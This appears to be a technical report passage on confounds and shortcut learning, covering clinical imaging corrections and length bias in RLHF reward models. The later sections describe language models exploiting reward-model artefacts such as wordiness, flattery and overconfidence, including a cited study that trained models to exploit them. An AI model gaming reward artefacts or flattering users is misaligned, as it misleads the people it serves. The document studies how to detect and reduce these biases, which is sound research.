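Some methods look for candidate shortcuts and then pass them to a method that needs named attributes. *UNMASK* does this for text in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes candidate patterns as true-or-false rules that a computer can run on any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the rules that correlate with a label, and then check the correlation again on held-out data.
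3. For each rule that the classifier appears to use, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. If the predicted probability of the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The confirmed rules sort the training data into groups for DFR or another method.

On MNLI, the first two steps selected ten patterns, and the third confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar language model with stronger pretraining. One of the patterns was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by ten, yet neither model relied on it.

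Naming the patterns then helped make the models more robust. One method combined the classifier with a small model that sees only the discovered patterns, and also reweighted the groups. It raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test in which words shared by two sentences are misleading. On CivilComments, DFR with the discovered groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training and a published 70.1% for DFR with hand-labelled groups. LEACE, given the discovered patterns to erase, reached 65.4%. It also lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, so removing a correctly named pattern can still harm the model.

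*UNMASK* can find only patterns that fit a true-or-false rule, which excludes most differences in topic and style. For example, it might detect a hospital's standard phrases but miss a diffuse difference between dictated and typed notes. It also relies on a language model to judge which patterns are unnecessary for the task, since the training data don't provide that information.

Causal effect regularisation starts from a list of recorded attributes and works out how much each should matter. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma first estimate TE_a, the average effect on the label of changing attribute a. They then train a classifier f to minimise

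L_task + R Σ_a E[(f(x) − f(x′_a) − TE_a)²],

where x′_a is the same input with attribute a changed and R sets the strength of the penalty. If the estimated effect is zero, as it should be for a hospital's letterhead, the penalty discourages any change in the prediction. A word such as "no" can have a real effect, and the model may then respond to it. The developer never has to sort the attributes into spurious and legitimate ones.

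The effect estimates are least reliable when the spurious correlation is strong, which is also when they matter most. In synthetic text with an unrecorded common cause, two estimators put the spurious attribute's effect on the label at 0.49 and 0.58 when the attribute agreed with that cause in 90% of examples, although its true effect was zero. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma prove for a simple linear classifier that rough estimates can suffice if the estimated effects of the legitimate attributes are sufficiently larger than those of the spurious ones. In their experiments with digits and tweets, their method made classifiers less sensitive to the spurious attribute than any alternative did, but average group accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. The method isn't guaranteed to work when the label causes the input, as a patient's condition does in clinical notes. It also can't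 correct for dictation unless someone has included it in the list of attributes.

Having several shortcuts can also make each one harder to detect. In the cat and dog pictures with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the model's answer, because the combined effect of the others outweighed it. Alavi found that a search for changed answers detected nothing in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in the model's score found all eight.

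After a method finds the confounds, it still has to remove them. One version of Alavi's method PEEL proposes shortcuts based on a model's mistakes, and on UrbanCars it correctly identified both the background and the object as shortcuts. When it could choose from a library of exact edits, retraining on the edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for DFR. When an image generator made the edits, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%. The generator rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic checks had actually changed the background.

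## Studies of clinical data

Clinical researchers seldom have to search for confounds, because studies routinely record each patient's age, sex and hospital, and brain scans also show how much the patient's head moved. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) point out that head motion varies with age and distorts the recorded brain signal. A model that seems to measure brain ageing might therefore be measuring head motion instead.

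Such a model might never fail, because the link between age and movement could hold in every hospital. It would still be useless, since movement is much cheaper to measure, and it would mislead anyone who took its success as a discovery about the brain. Researchers in this field often want to know whether the scan contains any information about the outcome beyond what the confound provides. This is a question about the data, and a model can be perfectly robust even if the scan contains no such information.

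Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, predicted grip strength from the brain scans of 1,045 young adults. On a test set of 75 people, their best model explained 54% of the variance in strength. But the men in the test set scored 126 on average and the women 109, and a similar model predicted sex from the scans with 93% accuracy. Predicting the average strength for each person's sex would have explained about 67% of the variance. To remove sex as a confound, they subtracted the average for each sex from both the scan measurements and the strength scores. The scans then explained only 7.5% of the remaining variance.

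In the reverse test, correcting the scans for grip strength reduced accuracy at identifying sex from 93% to 69%. Strength and sex are so closely related in this sample that correcting for either one removes much of the information about the other.

### Confound regression

Subtracting the average for each sex is the simplest case of confound regression, a standard method in brain imaging. The general procedure has four steps:

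1. On the training data, fit each feature x_j with a straight line in the confound: x_j ≈ a_j + b_j z.
2. Subtract the fitted part, which leaves the residual r_j = x_j − a_j − b_j z.
3. Train the model on the residuals.
4. For each new patient, compute the residuals from the patient's own features and confound, using the a_j and b_j from step 1.

Unlike the methods compared earlier in this report, step 4 requires knowing the confound's value for every new patient. This is rarely a problem when the confound is age or sex.

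Medical datasets are often small, so researchers usually test models by cross-validation. They divide the people into, say, ten folds, hold out one fold at a time for testing, and train on the other nine. Step 1 must then use only the nine training folds, because if researchers fit the lines once on everybody, the held-out people influence the features that the model trains on.

Fitting the lines used to remove confounds on everybody, instead of only on the training folds, can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2021) predicted sex from the resting brain activity of 377 people, with brain size and age as confounds. Fitting the lines on everybody brought accuracy close to chance, while fitting them on the training folds gave an estimate closer to the model's performance on 54 new people.

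Part of the drop may be arithmetic, because fitting the regression on all participants makes the correlation between each residual and the confound exactly zero over the whole dataset. If the residuals correlate positively with the confound in the training folds, they must correlate negatively in the held-out fold, so a model that learns the positive correlation makes errors on the held-out data. In a simulation by Chyzhyk and colleagues, fitting on all participants also hid a real link between the brain signal and the outcome.

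### How removing a confound can reveal it

Even with the right folds, confound regression can add the confound to features that barely contained it. In the two-hospital example, it changes the medical evidence the same way LEACE did. Subtracting each hospital's average turns positive evidence from 1 into 0.7 at A and 1.3 at B, and negative evidence from −1 into −1.3 at A and −0.7 at B. The evidence, previously a weak clue to the hospital, now identifies it every time. A decision tree, which sorts examples by whether a feature lies above or below a series of cut-offs, can easily use this to follow the hospital rule and score 80%, five points more than the evidence allowed before the correction. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem, because step 4 adds the hospital to the test features in the same way.

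*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love et al., 2022) investigates this effect and proposes a check for it. The check shuffles each feature at random among the patients, which destroys any information about the label, and then applies the correction and trains the model as before. In the example, shuffling leaves only a chance difference between the hospitals, such as averages of 0.02 at A and −0.02 at B. The correction turns positive evidence into 0.98 at A and 1.02 at B, and negative evidence into −1.02 at A and −0.98 at B. A tree can again identify each patient's hospital from these values and score 80%. The shuffled evidence alone would give 50%, so the extra accuracy can only have come from the correction.

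A few extreme values can cause leakage in continuous measurements too. Suppose 95% of the readings centre on zero in both patients and controls, while the other 5% lie near +10 in patients and −10 in controls. The group averages are then about 0.5 and −0.5. If the confound closely tracks the diagnosis, removing it subtracts roughly these averages. Most patients' readings then centre near −0.5 and most controls' readings near +0.5, although they overlapped completely before.

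Hamdan and colleagues first tested the most extreme case, using the label itself as the confound, so successful removal should have left the features unable to predict it. On data about which bank customers would open a term deposit, a small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after removal. It also reached 0.98 with shuffled features. The corrected features were almost identical to the originals, with a median correlation of 0.99, so the change would have been hard to notice by looking through the data. Across ten public datasets, performance rose on eight with decision trees and on seven with random forests, which combine many trees. With artificial confounds less closely related to the label, it still rose on five of the ten.

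They then tried to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. A random forest had an AUC of 0.71 without correction. Correcting for age, sex, education and a depression score raised it to 0.86, and correcting for the depression score alone raised it to 0.91. With shuffled speech features, the AUC after correcting for depression was still 0.84, so a clinic using the corrected model would have been diagnosing ADHD largely from a depression questionnaire.

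The shuffling check can miss leakage. In one simulation, the feature and the outcome were related only through the confound, yet the correction raised the variance explained from 29% to 42%. With shuffled features, the model explained none of the variance. Hamdan and colleagues also train a model on the fitted part from step 1, and treat better performance than with the original features as direct evidence of leakage. But with a single confound, the fitted part is only a rescaled copy of that confound, so better performance shows only that the confound predicts the outcome better than the features do. This makes leakage possible but doesn't prove that it happened.

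The simplest warning sign is a rise in performance after the correction, though this can be harmless, since removing a confound sometimes uncovers a signal it had hidden. Linear models are much less vulnerable because each corrected feature has the same average at both values of a binary confound.

### Subtracting only the confound's share

There is a second problem in the two-hospital example. Hospital A has more positive evidence only because more of its patients have the condition, yet confound regression treats the whole difference as the hospital's doing. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, avoids this by including the label in the fit:

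x = γ_Z z + γ_Y y + error.

The developer then subtracts only γ_Z z. This requires knowing each new patient's confound but not their label, because γ_Z comes from the training data. At both hospitals in the example, the evidence averages 0.5 in patients with the condition and −0.5 in patients without it, so γ_Z is zero and the method correctly leaves the evidence unchanged.

Chaibub Neto proves that ordinary regression weakens the link between feature and label by comparison. With every variable scaled to a variance of 1 and a single confound,

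Cov(x, y) = γ_Y after the causality-aware adjustment, and γ_Y(1 − ρ²) after ordinary regression,

where ρ is the correlation between label and confound. For the two hospitals, ρ is 0.6, so the covariance is 0.5 with the first method and 0.32 with the second. A weaker covariance doesn't always cost accuracy, and a linear classifier scores 75% here either way. But Chaibub Neto expected linear models to do better with the causality-aware features in general, proved this for squared error in some special cases, and found it in every simulation. The simulations may flatter the new method a little, because they fitted ordinary regression on the training and test data together.

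The two adjustments correspond to the two penalties in the theory section. Ordinary regression removes the overall association between feature and confound, while the causality-aware version aims to make them independent within each label, which is the right target when the label causes the input. Both assume linear relationships. In simulations with nonlinear relationships, predictions stayed correlated with the confound among cases with the same label. The causality-aware version also would not stop leakage in a decision tree, because the estimate of γ_Z from real data is rarely exactly zero, and subtracting even a tiny amount gives the evidence four different values again.

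### Choosing the test set instead

Chyzhyk and colleagues evaluate the model on people among whom the confound and the outcome are unrelated, without changing the training procedure. Relying on the confound therefore does not improve the model's test performance.

For a confound such as age, they start with the whole dataset and repeatedly discard four people, chosen with probability proportional to

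p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)).

This ratio is high for combinations that the association makes common, such as old people with low scores on a test of reasoning. It is the inverse of the weight used in joint balancing, so the procedure in effect balances the test set. When a fifth of the people remain, they become the test set, and the discarded people become the training set. In one dataset, the correlation between age and reasoning scores went from −0.67 to close to zero.

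Chyzhyk and colleagues compared this test with confound regression on two brain scan datasets and on survey data about income. The brain scans came from CamCAN (626 people aged 18 to 88) and a UK Biobank sample (9,302 people aged 40 to 70). Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table gives the average absolute error and, in parentheses, the error after shuffling the outcomes. A model has learned something only if its error is clearly below the figure in parentheses.

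| Outcome and confound | No correction | Confound regression, training data only | Balanced test set | Confound alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, head motion (CamCAN) | 6.17 (16.00) | 9.30 (15.79) | 6.49 (15.21) | 13.74 (15.22) |
| Fluid intelligence, age (CamCAN) | 4.10 (6.05) | 5.59 (6.04) | 4.31 (4.60) | 4.03 (5.70) |
| Age, head motion (UK Biobank) | 4.82 (6.95) | 8.23 (7.12) | 5.08 (7.26) | 6.24 (6.29) |
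| Income, qualifications (survey) | 0.79 (0.93) | 0.77 (0.93) | 0.85 (0.94) | 0.87 (0.93) |

The brain scans seemed to predict fluid intelligence well, but a person's age predicted it just as well. On the balanced test set, the scans did little better than chance. In CamCAN, by contrast, scans predicted age whether or not head motion could contribute to the prediction.

The two approaches give conflicting results on the UK Biobank. Confound regression made predictions of age worse than chance, while an ordinary model did well on the balanced test set. Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that the regression removed signal that age and motion share. This can't fully explain the result, because motion alone barely predicted age in that sample. In the income data, the correction reduced the error. Chyzhyk and colleagues suspect that it had added information about qualifications to the features, which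 is the leakage that Hamdan and colleagues describe.

A model can do well on a balanced test set and still rely on the confound. The first section's classifier for prevalences of 70% and 30% would score 75% on balanced data, even though its probabilities depended on the hospital. The method also needs many people with unusual combinations of confound and outcome. Otherwise it selects the same people repeatedly, and the cross-validation folds are no longer separate tests. Having several confounds makes the shortage worse.

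### An adversary that sees only healthy people

Confound regression needs features that exist before training starts, so it doesn't suit a network that learns its features from raw images. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, used a form of adversarial training instead. Their confounder-free network (CF-Net) extracts features from a scan and uses them to predict the diagnosis, while an adversary uses the same features to produce an estimate ĉ of the confound c. The feature extractor minimises

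L_diagnosis + λ corr²(c, ĉ),

while the adversary tries to make the correlation as large as possible. Using a correlation lets the method handle continuous confounds such as age.

Zhao and colleagues applied CF-Net to brain scans of 122 people with HIV and 223 healthy controls. The patients were 51 years old on average and the controls 45, so any feature that detects HIV also predicts age to some extent. An adversary trained on everyone would push the network to discard such features, so the researchers trained it on the controls alone. The controls all have the same diagnosis, so the features can predict their age only through normal ageing. This applies the idea behind the conditional penalty to one label instead of both.

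| Measure | Standard network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, patients and controls of similar age | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, younger people in that subset | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Younger patients correctly identified | 36.3% | 62.7% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for patients and controls. The standard network missed most of the younger patients, apparently because younger people in the training data were more likely to be healthy. CF-Net found many more of these patients. Its gain on the whole sample was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), but its gains in the age-matched subset and among younger people were.

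Zhao and colleagues also ran the kind of audit that earlier adversarial methods had failed. They trained a new network to predict age from the finished features and tested it on controls from the held-out fold. Its predictions correlated with true age at 0.95 for the standard network's features and 0.12 for CF-Net's.

It isn't always obvious which group to train the adversary on. In a second task, the network identified sex from the brain scans of 674 adolescents, with pubertal development as the confound. On a subset matched for development, the standard network had a balanced accuracy of 87.3%. CF-Net scored 88.5% with an adversary trained on boys, but it did worse than the standard network with one trained on girls (84.3%) or on everybody (83.3%). In theory either boys or girls would have been suitable, but Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the whole range of development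 while few girls were at an early stage.

### Masking weights in dementia detection

A year before the study of prompt arithmetic, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, tried to remove a confound by deleting parts of a trained network. The task was to detect dementia from transcripts of speech, and the confound was the speaker's gender. Their Dual Filter works as follows:

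1. Train one copy of BERT to detect dementia and another to detect gender, starting from the same weights. The second copy sees only transcripts from healthy people.
2. For each copy, list the weights that changed most during training.
3. In the dementia model, set some of the weights on the gender list to zero. The intersection mask deletes those that are also on the dementia list, the difference mask deletes those that are not, and the union mask deletes them all.

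A second method, the Extended Confounding Filter, uses one model. The developer trains it on dementia and then continues training it on gender, at first changing only the last layer and then including one more layer at a time. The filter deletes the 15% of weights that changed most in each part of the network that was allowed to change. It extends an older method that altered only the last layer, which was not enough here.

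Sheng and colleagues used data from two collections. In the DementiaBank data, 183 women and 107 men described a drawing. The Carolinas Conversation Collection provided 394 interviews with 70 people, and 323 of the interviews were with women. They sampled both collections so that half the examples were from women and half from people with dementia, then trained at one value of the shift ratio α and tested at its inverse.

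At a training α of 0.2, 83% of the men and 17% of the women had dementia, and the test set reversed these figures. The original DementiaBank model's false positive rates for men and women differed by 22 percentage points. An intersection mask covering 10% of the weights cut the difference to three points, while AUPRC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

This result is less good than it looks, because AUPRC should have risen. The link between gender and dementia was reversed in the test set, so relying on gender was harmful there, and balancing raised AUPRC under similar conditions in the toolkit benchmark. The mask therefore probably removed about as much useful information about dementia as harmful information about gender. Sheng and colleagues also conclude that the weights for gender and dementia are entangled.

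In a comparison at a training α of 3, the difference mask had the best trade-off between AUPRC and the gender gap on DementiaBank, and the Extended Confounding Filter had the best on the Carolinas data. Both new methods beat the older filter and two methods that add bias-reducing modules to a network. The comparison did not include joint balancing or a general robustness method such as Group DRO. Models trained and tested on balanced data had the highest AUPRC on both collections, which suggests that balancing would have been competitive.

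The DementiaBank experiments also had little data. Each used 750 examples from only 290 transcripts, so many were duplicates, and Sheng and colleagues warn that this weakens their findings. The model's performance still differed between men and women after balancing, which they take as a sign of confounding. But the signs of dementia may be clearer in one group's speech, just as hospital A's tests were better than hospital B's. A model that never uses gender would then still perform better for that group.

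### When the confound is also a risk factor

Sex is a known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that doesn't use it loses useful information. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this but still want predictions from speech to be independent of gender. These views are compatible if doctors treat the speech model's output as one piece of evidence and consider the patient's sex separately.

Suppose a speech pattern is three times as common in people with dementia as in people without it, among both men and women. At a clinic where 10% of the women and 5% of the men have dementia, the pattern raises the probability of dementia to 25% for a woman and 14% for a man. The doctor knows the patient's sex, so the speech model doesn't need to detect it. If the prevalences change, the doctor can update them without retraining the model. This approach works only if the pattern is equally informative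 for both sexes. Adjusting for sex also brings back unequal error rates, since a clinic that refers everyone above 20% would refer healthy women with the pattern but not healthy men with it.

Two confounds in the same scan can need different treatment. In many diseases, patients move more in the scanner than healthy people do, and they will probably do so wherever doctors use the model. Chyzhyk and colleagues therefore call it counterproductive to make the model discard this information, and recommend a balanced test set to check that the scan adds information beyond movement. But if one of two hospitals happened to recruit most of the patients, and the hospitals have different scanners, the model must not learn to recognise the scanner. By Rao and colleagues' definition, only the scanner is a confound here, because only its link to the disease is unrepresentative.

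HIV is a harder case because it speeds up brain ageing, so part of its effect on the brain looks like age. CF-Net receives the scan but not the patient's age, so it can't distinguish a normal 70-year-old brain from a 55-year-old brain that HIV has aged. Making its features independent of age among controls removes this part of the signal. Accuracy still rose, so the benefit of no longer associating youth with health must have outweighed the loss. Confound regression could keep the signal because it uses the patient's recorded age. If the researcher fits the regression line to healthy controls, the residual measures how much older a brain looks than is normal for the patient's age.

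### What existing records leave open

Researchers often can't tell from existing records how a suspected confound relates to the outcome. Depression, for example, might be a separate condition that happens to accompany ADHD, or a consequence of it. Removing its influence makes sense if it is separate, but may discard part of the disorder's effect if it is a consequence. A variable caused by both the input and the outcome is a collider, like helpfulness in the review example, and Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that correcting for it can create a false association.

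Zhao and colleagues warn that if everyone with the disease is older than every healthy control, no method is guaranteed to separate disease from age using the data alone. Recruiting patients and controls of similar ages solves this problem, but researchers can match only on confounds they thought of before the study began.

A correction may also fail to carry over to new patients. More and colleagues took models trained on people aged 22 to 37 and tested them on 484 people aged 6 to 85, scanned on a different machine. To correct for brain size, they tried reusing the regression lines from the first sample, fitting new lines to the second, and fitting one set of lines to both samples together. The joint fit gave the best accuracy for one type of brain measurement and the worst for another. It also left the corrected features correlated with brain size, so even the best result may have come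 from the confound.

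## Experiments on answer length in reward models

A reward model is a language model that scores answers. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to give that answer the higher score. They then train a second language model to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the scores depend on an accidental feature of the answers, the second model learns to produce more of it. The best-known such feature is length. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, so models trained this way often become wordier without becoming more helpful.

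Length is easier to measure than almost any other confound. Anyone can count the words in an answer exactly, even one a model has just written, whereas Kumar and colleagues had to estimate the topic of each Reddit post, and Delzer and Bender had trouble identifying which photographs had a watermark. But lengthening an answer also changes what it says, so an experimenter can't vary length alone in the way they can swap one hospital's letterhead for another's.

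### A separate head for length

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, an ordinary reward model r minimises

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers y⁺. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, split the score into two parts. Their reward model has two final outputs, or heads, which share one representation of the answer. During training, the model uses the sum of the quality score r_Q and the length score r_L in the loss above, with an added penalty:

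|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is the answer's length in tokens and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The penalty is lowest when r_Q has no correlation with length and r_L follows length perfectly. Another term pushes the weights of the two heads to be at right angles. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only r_Q.

ODIN was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. A rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN, yet ODIN predicted the raters' choices almost as accurately (69.2% against 70.1%). ODIN was more accurate than the ordinary model when raters preferred the shorter answer (45.4% against 39.3%) and less accurate when they preferred the longer one (82.4% against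 86.8%).

These figures imply that ODIN kept much of the preference for the longer of two answers, choosing it in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the raters. The correlation could still be near zero because it covers answers to many different prompts, while raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

The corrected scores still helped in RLHF. Chen and colleagues compared language models at equal answer lengths, with GPT-4 as the judge. The models trained with an ordinary reward model had more tuning and could also use an explicit length penalty, but above 210 tokens they scored lower than those trained with ODIN. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's, though they were instructed to value brevity.

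### Correcting the judge

Length also distorts the tests that researchers use to compare language models. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Asking the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

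P(win) = σ(model + φ tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction),

where ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the weight on length. The other two terms represent the model's quality and the difficulty of the instruction. To get the corrected win rate, they set ΔL to zero. The idea resembles back-door adjustment, except that the calculation fixes length at one value instead of averaging over several.

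After the correction, the same two requests moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). A developer could try to raise a model's score by cutting short the answers it was bad at, because the regression would then attribute the poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues made this harder by penalising large values of φ.

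### Answers to the wrong question

Other researchers try to remove many artefacts at once without naming them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, separate the reasons for a preference that depend on the prompt from those that depend on the answers alone. Length, bold type and stock opening phrases belong to the second kind. To stop a reward model from using them, Liu and colleagues moved answers between prompts and labelled the new pairs by two rules:

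- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer written for another prompt.
- Two answers written for other prompts tie.

An answer from another prompt is about as likely to be longer as shorter, so neither length nor any other feature of the answers alone predicts the label in these pairs. The method works much like balancing. In the original 700,000 pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues added about 1.7 million swapped pairs, keeping only those that an ordinary reward model judged badly. In many of these, the off-topic answer was presumably the longer one, because preferred answers in the enlarged dataset were slightly shorter on average than rejected ones.

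A reward model could still label every swapped pair correctly while keeping its entire length bias on the original pairs, by first checking whether each answer fits the prompt and using length only when both do. The method therefore depends on the model learning to ignore length everywhere, which the training data do not require.

Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred answers. They then added the same phrase to random answers and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. The robust reward model (RRM) chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model.

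### Naming what should matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, name the features that a reward model *should* use. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. Each rewrite forms a preference pair with the original. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

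−Σ_preferences log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ_ties [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The second sum is smallest when tied answers get equal scores. Since the rewrites may change length as well as quality, the ties help stop the model from learning that length itself matters.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the Gemma-2-9B version of Crome reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for an ordinary model. Most of its lead over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome also beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

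These results show robustness to many surface changes but give little evidence about length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite a later version of the Crome study, in which the language model trained with Crome wrote answers averaging 3,445 in length, against 3,572 with an ordinary reward model. The answers were only 4% shorter, although the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

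### One direct comparison

Liu and colleagues ran the only direct comparison here between a method that explicitly targets length and one that doesn't. They used each reward model to rank answers from Gemma-2-9B, then trained the same language model on the best and worst answers.

| Reward model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
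| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 8.39 |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 8.31 |

ODIN shortened answers by 35% and RRM by 29%, so the general method achieved about four fifths of the reduction although it does not target length specifically. RRM also had the higher win rate, both with and without a correction for length, while ODIN scored marginally higher on MT-Bench, which rates conversations on a ten-point scale. Without the length correction, ODIN's win rate was lower than the ordinary model's. This may be because the judge favoured long answers or because some of ODIN's answers had lost useful content.

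RRM's developers ran this comparison and reported no uncertainty for it. However, Lichang Chen is an author of both the RRM and ODIN papers, which makes a careless implementation of ODIN less likely. Results from other groups are worse for ODIN. Lamparth and colleagues describe one reimplementation whose answers won 28% of comparisons with those of an ordinary model and lost 31%. In another, ODIN's length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, against 19.0% for the ordinary model. That is below the 17.0% of the model it started from, so the training may have failed.

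A fall in length is also an imperfect measure of success, because nobody has established how long the answers should be. The comparison covers only length. Liu and colleagues did not include ODIN in their test with the planted phrase, and Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM but not with ODIN.

### What remains after a length correction

A correction for length bias can fail to remove that bias. Lamparth and colleagues retested a calibration method that estimates the usual score for each length and subtracts it. Averaged over five reward models, it cut the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among 64 answers to the same prompt, the comparison that matters when a reward model is used to choose between answers, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher,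 though on mathematics problems all five tended to score longer answers higher.

They also retested a method from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which finds the direction in the reward model's representation that distinguishes long answers from short ones and projects it out. The method reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the length-controlled win rate for four. Daniel Fein worked on both papers, so this is not an independent test of the better method.

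Other artefacts remain when length is held constant. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model, in which researchers rewrote answers without changing their length. The model rewarded 10 of 17 features that a stronger language model judged undesirable, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of artefact and found severe failures on some. Its analysis suggests that these weaknesses occupy several directions in a model's representation, so removing one direction for length would leave others.

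Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another, as with the car backgrounds and objects. For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues derive when this happens in a simple case. Suppose that the score is

a × length + b × flattery + w × quality,

and that in the original language model's answers each feature has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Flattery and quality are unrelated, but length has a correlation of ρ with flattery and κ with quality. RLHF normally includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best model under this penalty has an average flattery of (b + ρa)/β and an average quality of (w + κa)/β. Removing length from the score therefore changes flattery by −ρa/β and quality by −κa/β.

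With a = b = w = β = 1, ρ = −0.3 and κ = 0.4, the length correction raises flattery from 0.7 to 1.0 and lowers quality from 1.4 to 1.0. If ρ were positive, the correction would reduce flattery, so its effect on flattery depends on whether flattering answers tend to be short or long.

Evidence conflicts on how discouraging long answers would affect flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, which suggests that discouraging length could increase flattery. However, they also cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which training a model to exploit either wordiness or flattery increased the other as well, which suggests that discouraging length could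 reduce flattery.

Lamparth and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with a penalty on the number of tokens in each answer. They tried three penalty strengths, with four random seeds for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on short factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
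| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The last row measures flattery, which didn't change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the other results as a shift in bias from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly, and a model under pressure to be brief may drop its caveats first. But the experiment didn't directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. Confidence rose by only four points while factual accuracy fell by 15, so the evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that the bias shifted to confidence.

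No study here measures how a length-specific method and a general one affect flattery or formatting on the same data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes a flattery test but leaves out several rival methods because they were designed mainly for length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) criticises methods such as ODIN for generally handling only one bias. That is accurate about their design, but it doesn't show whether they leave flattery unchanged or make it worse. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of bias correction and found none that reported enough about untargeted features to answer this question.

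### When longer answers are better

A longer answer may be better because it contains more. Length is therefore an entangled attribute, like the hospital in the medical example when hospital A has better tests, and removing all its influence on the reward also removes some information about quality.

Suppose that a good answer to a history question is one that gives many correct reasons, and that each reason takes 30 words. The number of reasons has a standard deviation of 1. Answers also contain padding, which has a standard deviation of 30 words and is unrelated to the number of reasons. A reward model that simply counts reasons is perfect, but its scores correlate with length. The regression line of score on length has a slope of 1/60, so subtracting it gives

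reasons − length/60 = reasons/2 − padding/60.

The corrected score has no correlation with length, but it is worse. An extra reason now adds half a point instead of one, and 30 words of padding lower the score by half a point. An answer with one more reason and 40 more words of padding would now score lower than a worse answer without them. The original score was already what a developer should want, because padding did not change it.

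Correcting for length bias can reduce a reward model's accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two existing methods, a length penalty and the calibration that Lamparth and colleagues retested, improved accuracy where the preferred answer was shorter but often reduced it where the preferred answer was longer. ODIN showed the same pattern on its own test data. *One Bias After Another* reports that some newer reward models trained to avoid length bias now prefer concise wrong answers.

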